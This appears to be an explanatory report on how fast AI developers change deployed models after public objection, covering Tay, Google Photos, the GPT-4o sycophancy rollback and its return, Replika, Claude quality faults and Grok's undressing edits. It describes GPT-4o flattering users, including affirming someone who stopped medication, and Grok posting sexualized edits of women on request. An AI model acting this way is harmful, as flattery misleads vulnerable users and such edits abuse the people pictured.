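# How Long AI Developers Take to Change Model Behavior After Public Objection

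## What counts as the delay, and what a developer can change

Companies can change their AI systems, such as chatbots, photo taggers and coding assistants, after release, and they often do so because people complain. After a user posts a screenshot of an insult, a newspaper reports a problem or a regulator asks questions, the developer may edit, restrict or withdraw the system, or do nothing. When developers have acted, they have taken anywhere from a few hours to many years.

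Complaints matter because testing before release does not catch every fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons. The testing tools are young, and nobody can foresee every use. Some failures appear only after release, when a system interacts with hostile users and other software, and some harms take time to build up. The first person to see a fault that testing missed may well be someone outside the company.

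### The dates of an episode

An episode of objection and response has up to six dates:

- Start of the behavior: the day on which the system first acted in the disputed way, often the day of a launch or an update.
- First objection: the earliest dated public complaint about the behavior, whether or not anyone noticed it.
- Wide attention: the day on which the complaint reached major media, a government or a mass of users.
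- Acknowledgement: the developer's first public reply that admits the behavior.
- First change: the first alteration that users could notice, such as a new instruction, a block, a return to an earlier version or a withdrawal.
- Lasting repair: a change that later testing shows to have removed the behavior and kept it away.

The response delay is the time from objection to first change, and it needs a stated starting date. If users had complained unheard for months, counting from when the objection gained wide attention understates the delay. But counting from the first objection can be unfair to a developer that had no realistic way of finding one obscure post. The channel is how the objection reached the developer, whether through users, the press, a regulator, a court, a legislature or outside testers.

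Acknowledgement gets its own date because people easily mistake it for a change. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Its editors tag official replies from developers and operators as "responses". A response must at least acknowledge the incident, but it need not announce a change. In *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the reactions that news articles reported after thousands of incidents. They warn that a reported reaction may be only a promise, and they did not check whether anyone kept it or whether it helped.

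Delays can differ within a single episode, as they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works before it answers) on March 4, 2026, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Two more changes followed, and each of the three hurt a different group of users at a different time. Anthropic says it made one fix on April 10. It added the last harmful change, an instruction to be less wordy, on April 16 and removed it on April 20, by which time it had dealt with all three problems.

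Anthropic removed the wordiness instruction four days after adding it, but it took 47 days from March 4 to fix everything. A customer who complained about declining quality in early March waited about six weeks for all the fixes, while one who first complained on April 17 waited three days. Anthropic had been investigating reports since early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from ordinary complaints, and neither its staff's own use of the product nor its internal tests reproduced the faults. Part of a delay can therefore be time in which the developer has heard the objection but does not yet know whether to believe it.

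### What a developer can alter, and how fast

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides changes to a deployed AI system into three layers. The model layer is the trained model itself, whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The system layer surrounds the model and includes standing instructions, filters, the tools and documents the model can use, the rules that assign requests to models, and the amount of computation used for each answer. The surface layer covers differences between the ways people access the system. A company's chatbot may behave differently from its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model, and a company may swap one model for another mid-session.

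The Claude Code episode took place entirely outside the model layer: Anthropic never touched the weights. That is typical of quick corrections. The usual tools are these:

- System prompt. This is standing text that the developer places before every conversation. Editing it requires no training, so a new version can take effect almost immediately.
- Classifier. This is a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them. Adding a forbidden word is quick work. Teaching the program to recognize a new kind of harm takes examples and testing.
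- Routing. A company with several models can send certain requests to a more cautious one. The rule is easy to write, provided that the cautious model already exists.
- Rollback. The developer returns users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. This helps only if the earlier version lacked the fault.
- New post-training. Post-training follows a model's initial training and shapes its manner and its refusals. The developer has to collect data, train the model and test it again for side effects, so this is the slow option.
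- Withdrawal. The developer switches off the system or one of its features. It is technically fast and commercially expensive.

A user who complains about a fault that only training can remove has to wait for the next release, even when releases are frequent. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts major releases at once or twice a year, with known safety gaps left open in between. That schedule already looks out of date, since the wordiness instruction of April 2026 affected two successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model, 4.6 and 4.7, that were in service at the same time.

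Arif and colleagues proposed something in between, which leaves the model's weights frozen and puts a short "patch" in front of every input. The patch consists of 50 strings of numbers that the model processes as if they were words. They first train the patch to make the faulty model imitate a safer model's answers, then refine it on pairs of answers, treating the safer model's answer as the better one. For one version of Llama 2, the patch added 0.003% to the number of parameters. In tests on toxic language, it cut toxicity substantially, while a written instruction to "generate safe responses" achieved little. A reworded version of that instruction also did little against gender bias.

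These results are only a weak reason for caution about system prompts, the fastest tool, because the models tested were small and old by 2026 standards, and commercial chatbots probably follow instructions better. The patch also requires that someone already have a model that behaves properly, to use as the example to imitate.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote with catastrophic risks in mind, but their range of "deployment corrections" fits lesser faults too. They sort the options into five groups:

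- Restrictions on users: blocking some people, or keeping the service open only for a trusted list.
- Limits on frequency: capping the number of requests per hour, of users or of applications.
- Restrictions on capabilities or features: shortening the text that a model can take into account, resetting conversations after a number of turns, filtering outputs, or preventing the model from setting itself new sub-goals.
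- Restrictions on use: banning high-stakes applications, or taking away tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: anything from removing the model from the market to destroying its files.

A developer can combine these tools, and can set some of them to trigger automatically where a failure would spread faster than staff could respond. Nearly all of them restrict the model without changing its tendencies. The exceptions involve further training, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that even training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. The main reason to distinguish the first change from a lasting repair is that the tools that work within hours mostly affect what reaches the user rather than the model's tendencies.

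All of this applies only when the developer controls access. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

Outsiders also have trouble dating a change that nobody announces. Abraham and Bucknall, who scored providers on how well they disclose such changes, define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience and is not publicly disclosed. If a developer quietly repairs a fault, the people who complained never learn when or whether it happened. The developer may also bring the fault back by accident in a later update. In both cases, the only evidence is how the system behaves on the day someone tests it.

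### Tay: withdrawn within a day

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on Wednesday, March 23, 2016. Twitter users soon had it posting racist and sexist remarks. In a complaint dated March 24 and reprinted in Fortune (2016), the game developer Zoë Quinn shared a screenshot of Tay's insult and said it had taken only hours to ruin the bot. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and shut Tay down early on Thursday, The Express Tribune reported. O'Brien and colleagues report that Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours.

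The exact response delay is unknown, because Quinn's complaint is dated but not timed and may not have been the first. The delay was under 16 hours, the time from Tay's launch to the response, since nobody could object to Tay's tweets before the launch. Counting from the start of the behavior rather than from the first objection makes almost no difference, because both came within the same day. Users objected publicly on the same platform where Tay was posting.

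Microsoft withdrew Tay before it apologized. On Thursday, a company representative said that Microsoft was "making adjustments" and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized in a blog post on Friday, March 25, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. In the post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had still overlooked this particular attack. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

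Withdrawing a system removes a behavior only while the system stays off. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on March 30 during testing, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay tweeted about drugs, and the company shut it down again. Microsoft later replaced Tay with another chatbot, Zo, so Tay never got a lasting repair.

Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours in 2016, is a poor guide to how fast a developer would pull a product that people depend on. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with Galactica, a model that Meta withdrew after three days because it produced made-up information. Neither system had been running long enough for other businesses to build on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it. That seems right, because withdrawing such a model would now break customers' own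 software.

### Google Photos: a block that outlived the promise

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. On June 28, Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, tweeted a screenshot showing that the app had filed pictures of him and a friend, both of them Black, under "Gorillas". Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied about two hours later, and a couple of hours after that he wrote that a fix was on its way, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Zunger soon added that Google had already taken steps to keep the same mistake from happening to other people. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that he also described longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Google formally apologized late on Wednesday, July 1, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Google apologises after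 photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015).

The acknowledgement took hours, and the first change took days at most. The start of the behavior is harder to date. If the fault had been in the app since launch, about a month passed before anyone noticed a complaint about it.

Google's change was to block the word "gorilla". Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test of the app on 40,000 images, many of them of animals. Searches for pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans worked, but "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed that it had censored "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

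By 2023, Google had widened its block on primate labels in Google Photos, and some searches that had worked five years earlier no longer did. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a test with 44 images in which searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys returned no results. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labeling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. Two former employees traced the original error to a training collection with too few photos of Black people, a problem that blocking labels does not fix.

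The block was a defensible precaution, but it is hard to accept as the kind of repair that Google promised in 2015. Neither test turned up the insulting label again, which could support calling the block a lasting repair. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label, at least for a while, because people seldom need to search for gorillas and another such error would do real damage. But the block also took an ordinary function away from everybody and left outsiders unable to check whether the software still mistook people for gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, suspected that Google could by then tell primates from people but was unwilling to risk its reputation on it.

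There is little later evidence. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reported complaints that the app's newer search tool gives inaccurate results in general, so a failed search for a monkey would no longer show whether the block is still there.

### Counting the cases that have not ended

In May 2023, Google Photos still had no demonstrated repair after almost eight years. A case like this gives only a minimum delay, but leaving such cases out of a comparison makes developers look faster than they are.

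Suppose developers change four behaviors after 1, 3, 10 and 30 days, and leave two others unchanged through 400 days of complaints. The median delay is 6.5 days without the two open cases and 20 days with them. Nobody can yet calculate the average for all six, but the median is already known because the open cases will have the longest delays whatever happens next. Statisticians call such observations censored, and the standard practice is to record them as "at least 400 days".

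Open cases may well be the majority. Of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined, only 48 had a tagged response from a developer or operator. That figure doesn't measure how many behaviors developers changed, because the editors began tagging responses in 2023 and a company can change a system without announcing it. But it does suggest that well-documented episodes with an apology and a date, such as Tay and Google Photos, are unusual.

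### Why developers respond at all

In the Tay and Google Photos episodes the pressure came from public embarrassment, with no court or regulator ordering the change. Companies have other reasons to act. Unhappy customers can leave, and Anthropic reset the usage limits of every Claude Code subscriber after weeks of complaints. Popchanovska and colleagues list legal and reputational damage alongside financial loss among the costs of a failure, and Google was still avoiding the word "gorilla" eight years after one tweet. Objectors can also hold a company to its own stated rules, and Microsoft's apology for Tay appealed to the company's "principles and values". The same motives can also slow a developer down. O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown may break customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor, so that a careful company loses ground to a careless one. Denying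 a problem is easier in the short run, but Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial prolongs the harm by holding up information that regulators, courts and the public need. Knowing who is responsible does not help much either. Richards and colleagues found that many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses, and they saw tentative signs that organizations get more substantial answers than individual users do.

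## User complaints that led to rollbacks and restored models

Developers can respond quickly when many users object at once to a problem that anyone can see. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and rolled it back within a week because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this went against the facts or their own interests.

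### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short statement from the week of the rollback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 and is far more detailed. Together they give this sequence:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI starts sending the update to users. It expects a subtle change and does not actively announce it.
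- Friday, April 25: The rollout is complete.
- Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27: Staff watch early usage and feedback. By Sunday they can see that the model is not behaving as they intended.
- Late Sunday night: OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI starts returning everyone to the previous version. This takes about 24 hours, because staff want to keep the service stable.
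- Friday, May 2: OpenAI publishes the long explanation.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US federal technologists, collects examples of what users had reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a messenger from God.

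The first objection is hard to date exactly, but it cannot be older than the rollout, so OpenAI made its first change, an edit to the system prompt, less than four days after the earliest possible complaint. It had finished the rollback by about Tuesday. Before OpenAI explained the edit, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote about it and called it a temporary fix. The edit may also have undone part of the cause, since Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

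### Training on thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI's main explanation concerns post-training. The company first trains a model on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers in ChatGPT.

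A small example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model could reply honestly or flatteringly. The main reward signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' ratings would give them 0.3 and 0.9. The total score is the weighted sum:

total = (weight of main signal × main score) + (weight of ratings × rating score)

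With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.62. A modest shift to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the honest answer to 0.60 and raises the flattering one to 0.66, so training will now push the model toward flattery in every similar conversation.

In its May 2 account, OpenAI says it believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment. Besides using thumbs ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In some cases a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so in general.

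Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

### What testers noticed before release

The update got through all of OpenAI's checks. The automated tests of behavior generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, not flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic.

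Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to the new model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Managers relied on that result and launched the model, which OpenAI has since said was the wrong call.

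The A/B test was badly suited to detecting this fault. It relied on ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, which is much the same feedback that the new reward signal had used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should be expected to do well on such a test. Users also need longer than a short trial to find out that advice they enjoyed was bad.

Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers in the year before the update and had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing in the month of its release. The link between these changes and the update's sycophancy is circumstantial. More testing time might have produced a sycophancy test, but by OpenAI's account, the company already had the relevant information and released the update anyway.

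OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to announce even subtle updates, and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics were good. The rollback removed the worst version but may not have been a lasting fix, since the earlier GPT-4o was not especially blunt either. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, thought a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. As of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

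OpenAI was still working on the same tendency over a year later. Its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, from August 2026, reports, among other improvements, that a much newer model offers a correction when simply agreeing would not be useful.

### The opposite complaint: GPT-4o removed and returned

In August 2025, a little over three months after the rollback, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Many people hated it and wanted GPT-4o back, some for the warmth that others had found excessive in April.

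OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, and protests started within hours under #Keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within about a day, as an optional older model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes the delay less precisely, as "within days". Some customers still lacked access, including one person who had named the chatbot Solace and complained of being stuck without it on a Teams account, a workplace subscription.

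OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protest had bought about six months.

Lai studied what the protesters were objecting to. Using X's official search tool, Lai collected every public English-language post with the hashtag from August 6 to 14 and kept 1,482 after removing duplicates and the like. Two researchers read all of the posts and sorted them using a list of ten categories, with high agreement (0.93, where 1 is perfect). About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work, such as creative projects that people had built around the way it behaved. About 6% expressed both. Most posts (59%) fit none of the ten categories.

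Lai then tested the idea that private disappointment turned into a public campaign because people protest in terms of rights when they feel a company has taken a choice away from them. A program graded each post's language about lost choice from 0 (none) to 3 (words such as "forced" or "imposed"), and searched separately for language about users' rights and consent. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of those that did not, and in 51.6% of posts with the strongest wording. Expressions of grief and attachment showed no such pattern.

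The 51.6% is 16 of 31 posts, so Lai rightly treats it as suggestive. The larger comparison is firmer, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.68 for the ratio between the two groups. But it shows only that two ways of talking tend to occur together, which is unsurprising, since someone who writes that OpenAI forced a model on them is likely to write about the right to choose as well.

The sample matters more for the question of whom OpenAI was answering. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, averaging almost four each, while hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week. The study covers a single hashtag in English, so there were certainly more objectors, but it doesn't show what the typical user wanted. The collection also continues past the day GPT-4o came back, and mixes thanks and follow-up demands with the original protest.

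Lai offers a plausible reason why the protest was so loud. A dissatisfied customer can leave or complain, and the protesters felt they could not leave. People who regarded GPT-4o itself as the companion could not take it to another company. One wrote of a chatbot named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai recommends that companies plan for retiring a model, with archives, optional access to old versions, or ways to carry a relationship over to the next model.

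### Replika and grief after an update

A smaller case came earlier, in February 2023, when Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from Replika, its AI companion app. Luka acted after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection.

Luka partly reversed itself in late March 2023, about six weeks after the removal, when it restored the older version only for people who had joined before February. The company had received opposing objections from a regulator and its customers, and it ended up giving each of them part of what they wanted.

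Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared reactions to Replika's change and to GPT-5. They analyzed 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT Reddit forums, covering the 30 days before and after each update (reported in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its dominant emotion, and checked for expressions of loss and mentions of mental health.

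Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had turned into somebody else. About 20% of the posts expressing this loss on the Replika forum, and about 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These percentages describe posts, and a forum fills up with angry people after an unpopular change, so they don't measure what share of users was grieving. De Freitas notes that the study analyzed wording and made no clinical assessment, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average. He expects ordinary users to react too, but less strongly. He doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself and says it can make people more resilient, but he worries that a company's decisions can then hurt them.

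Some of the #Keep4o protesters seem to have suffered when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so it is hard to dismiss them as merely resistant to change. OpenAI could easily have given them more warning. It had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but users complained that it hadn't warned them about losing GPT-4o.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

A decline in quality is much harder to prove than flattery or a missing model, since every chatbot sometimes gives bad answers. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of complaints that its Claude models had gotten worse. In both cases the users were right, and the company took weeks to confirm it.

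In early August 2025 some users began reporting that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the machinery that runs the models:

- Misrouting. From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.
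- Stray characters. From August 25, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed it on September 2.
- A compiler fault. Compilers translate programs for particular chips, and a bug in one of them sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. Anthropic reversed the change that had exposed the bug on September 4 for one model and on September 12 for another.

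Anthropic did not start investigating until late August because the early reports looked like the usual complaints. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules, which protect customers, also made the bugs harder to find by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Much of the delay arose because the first fault was rare and unevenly spread. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so a few people had a consistently bad experience while most noticed nothing, and their contradictory reports looked like noise. Even if the 0.8% of requests affected had been spread evenly, a customer sending 50 requests would have had only about a one-in-three chance of meeting the fault.

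In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a fault related to the compiler bug. In August 2025 it removed the workaround because it believed it had solved the underlying cause, but the removal exposed a deeper problem that the workaround had been hiding.

On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two issues as resolved, including a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. A September 12 update added that the bug had also affected Opus 3, which Anthropic had learned from further user reports.

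Anthropic then promised more sensitive tests. Seven months later, it had to explain a decline in Claude Code, and it had again struggled to recognize the early reports. Willison (2026) observed that users had been complaining for about two months and that their complaints were grounded in real problems.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026 in response to complaints about long pauses. Other users then objected that the assistant had become less intelligent. Anthropic first tried notices and a more visible setting so that people could raise the effort themselves, but most kept the default. It reversed the change on April 7, after 34 days.

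Anthropic took 15 days to fix a separate bug, which it introduced on March 26 and fixed on April 10. To save computation, it had tried to delete the model's old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to do this once but kept doing it at every later step, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its actions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

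Anthropic withdrew the instruction to be less wordy four days after adding it, although it had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop, but only after staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Users would find it nearly impossible to demonstrate a drop that small with a screenshot.

Anthropic told users about the lower effort in a message inside the program when it made the change. But OpenAI lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 without disclosing it, a clear example of what Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the model's public release to July 9, so customers had had little time to learn how it normally performed.

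### The protest over GPT-5.6

OpenAI's more recent model retirements suggest that user protest is less effective now than it was in 2025. The company brought back GPT-4o that year, which might have led users to believe that protest works.

In early October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5, a model from April of that year, from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex on October 14. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that no plan would keep it as an older option, even the expensive ones for businesses, and that complaints quickly filled the replies to the announcement. The article also objected that newer models tend to use more computation on each answer, so a forced move can raise customers' costs. The removal seems to have gone ahead, since OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a range of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models as of November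 21 and does not mention GPT-5.5.

One of the two replacements OpenAI had recommended in October was GPT-5.6 Sol. The same help page told customers that the rollout of GPT-6 would not retire older models they could select. Three days later, the press reported a retirement date for GPT-5.6. This did not strictly contradict the page, because the replacement was GPT-6.2, a later model than GPT-6, but customers who had relied on the page could understandably feel misled.

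Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported on November 24 that fans of GPT-5.6 considered GPT-6.2 inferior, and one complaint was that "this is painful". *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), from the Spanish outlet Qué!, gave the retirement date as December 23 and described protests on X. A customer who had moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-October would have to move again ten weeks later.

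No reversal had been reported by December 5. By then the protest had lasted at least 11 days, much longer than OpenAI took to bring back GPT-4o. It was still too early to call the protest a failure, because GPT-5.6 was due to remain available for another 18 days and OpenAI could change its mind before or after then.

The difference has a few possible explanations, which can't be settled while the protest is still going on. In August 2025 people learned of the loss after it happened, whereas this time they had about a month's notice. That at least loosely fits Lai's finding about lost choice, because a warning gives people time to adapt even if they have no say. OpenAI now replaces models every few months, so keeping each one for the users who like it would mean running a growing number of old models. Users of GPT-5.6 may also be less attached to it.

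### What the fast cases have in common

The table measures every delay from the first day users could have objected, which makes the delays easier to compare. Each figure is therefore the maximum possible delay, except for the protest that is still open, where the figure is a minimum.

| What users objected to | Objection possible from | First change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o removed | August 7, 2025 | about August 8 | about 1 day |
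| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | under 4 days |
| Claude's stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 days |
| Claude Code's lower effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 (default reversed) | 34 days |
| Replika's erotic chat removed | February 2023 | late March 2023 | about 6 weeks, older accounts only |
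| GPT-5.6's retirement | by November 24, 2026 | none by December 5 | at least 11 days |

In nearly every case that ended, the developer had an earlier model or version to return to. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o in April and GPT-4o itself in August, and Luka still had the old Replika. Anthropic also made most of its repairs by undoing a recent change. This is the closest thing to a condition the cases share, and it limits what complaints can achieve. They can lead a developer to restore a recent version, but that doesn't help if every version of the model has behaved the same way.

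How easily people could see a problem explains much of the remaining difference in response times. One screenshot could show the flattery, and anyone could see that GPT-4o was gone, while Claude's faults appeared only in some sessions. Of the three Claude faults behind the 2025 complaints, the stray characters were the most visible, and Anthropic fixed them fastest. Replika is an exception. Its users could see the change immediately but still waited weeks, presumably because a regulator's concern had led to the change.

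Whether users pay seems to matter less than one might expect. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August only for paying customers, but the April rollback covered everyone. The protest over GPT-5.6 also involves paying customers, since OpenAI did not offer the Sol version on its Free or Go plans. An older version exists, but OpenAI has so far conceded nothing. An older version and paying customers make a quick reversal possible, but the company must still be willing to make it.

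### The public and the most vocal customers

The April rollback is the strongest evidence that responding quickly serves the public. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, most of whom presumably never complained. A relatively small number of people posted absurd or alarming answers, and within days everyone stopped receiving them. Anthropic's 2026 repairs also improved the product for customers who had noticed nothing, and the company says users made those repairs possible by sending in feedback or posting examples that staff could reproduce.

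It is less clear that OpenAI was right to bring back GPT-4o. The decision gave a group of attached customers what they wanted and harmed no one who preferred GPT-5. But it also kept available a model that some of them relied on for emotional support, and OpenAI had admitted in May that flattery could raise safety concerns over mental health and emotional dependence. Reducing that dependence would have meant disappointing the people who were protesting. A slower approach might have been better, such as a long farewell period with help for people who were struggling.

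After the rollback, OpenAI proposed to avoid the conflict by letting users choose among several personalities. It wrote that one default cannot suit everyone, and that it was also looking for "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults. Choice would satisfy many of the people who wrote under #Keep4o. It works well for tone or length but badly for sycophancy, because the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may be the ones who would choose it.

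Complaints in general have the same problem, because people object much faster to what annoys them, such as a slow program, a cold manner or a stupid answer, than to what pleases them. Users who tried the flattering version before the April release seemed to like it. The public objections came largely from people who found the flattery ridiculous or frightening. Someone who believes a chatbot that calls them a messenger from God has no reason to report a fault. Objections to that kind of harm tend to come later and from others, including the families and state attorneys general who have sued OpenAI.

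## Press exposure and government orders

The complaints about ChatGPT's flattery came from its users. User complaints work badly when a chatbot does what its user asks and harms someone else. In 2025 and 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make strangers in photographs appear undressed. These users had no reason to complain, and the women and children in the photographs often weren't using Grok. The objections reached X and xAI mainly through journalists, researchers and governments.

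### The warning of May 2025

The earliest firmly dated press report, *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025), appeared on May 6, 2025. It described a discovery by Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo with the words "remove her clothes", and Grok would post an edited copy showing her in a bikini or lingerie. Grok refused requests for full nudity, which specialized "nudify" apps usually grant. Maiberg still considered Grok's editing particularly bad because it was so easy to use and the picture often appeared publicly under the woman's own post.

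There were probably earlier complaints. Newcombe writes in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya, where the news site Citizen Digital called it a recent trend.

xAI seems to have reacted almost at once. According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok answered such requests with "I can't help with that" on images posted after May 7. The first change therefore came a day or so after the press report, with no government involved. It was also narrow. Grok had reportedly received an earlier fix after it made pictures of Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, in a bikini, but that fix hadn't protected ordinary women. Some older pictures stayed online after the new one. DUBAWA's *How X users are exploiting Grok AI’s prompt to undress women* (2025), from a Nigerian fact-checking project, describes an altered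 photo that had 121,700 views as of May 24.

X did not immediately answer Maiberg's request for comment. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok to explain itself, it generated a kind of apology that cited "a gap in our safeguards" and included a promise to review policies. This shouldn't count as an acknowledgement by the developer, because a chatbot will generate an apology for almost anyone who asks for one and has no control over company policy.

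### The surge in late December

Over the following months, xAI made Grok more permissive. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), a policy brief from a Paris nonprofit, dates the launch of a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website to August 2025. Requests to undress people on X grew throughout December. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they surged soon after X launched a feature for altering images and video late that month.

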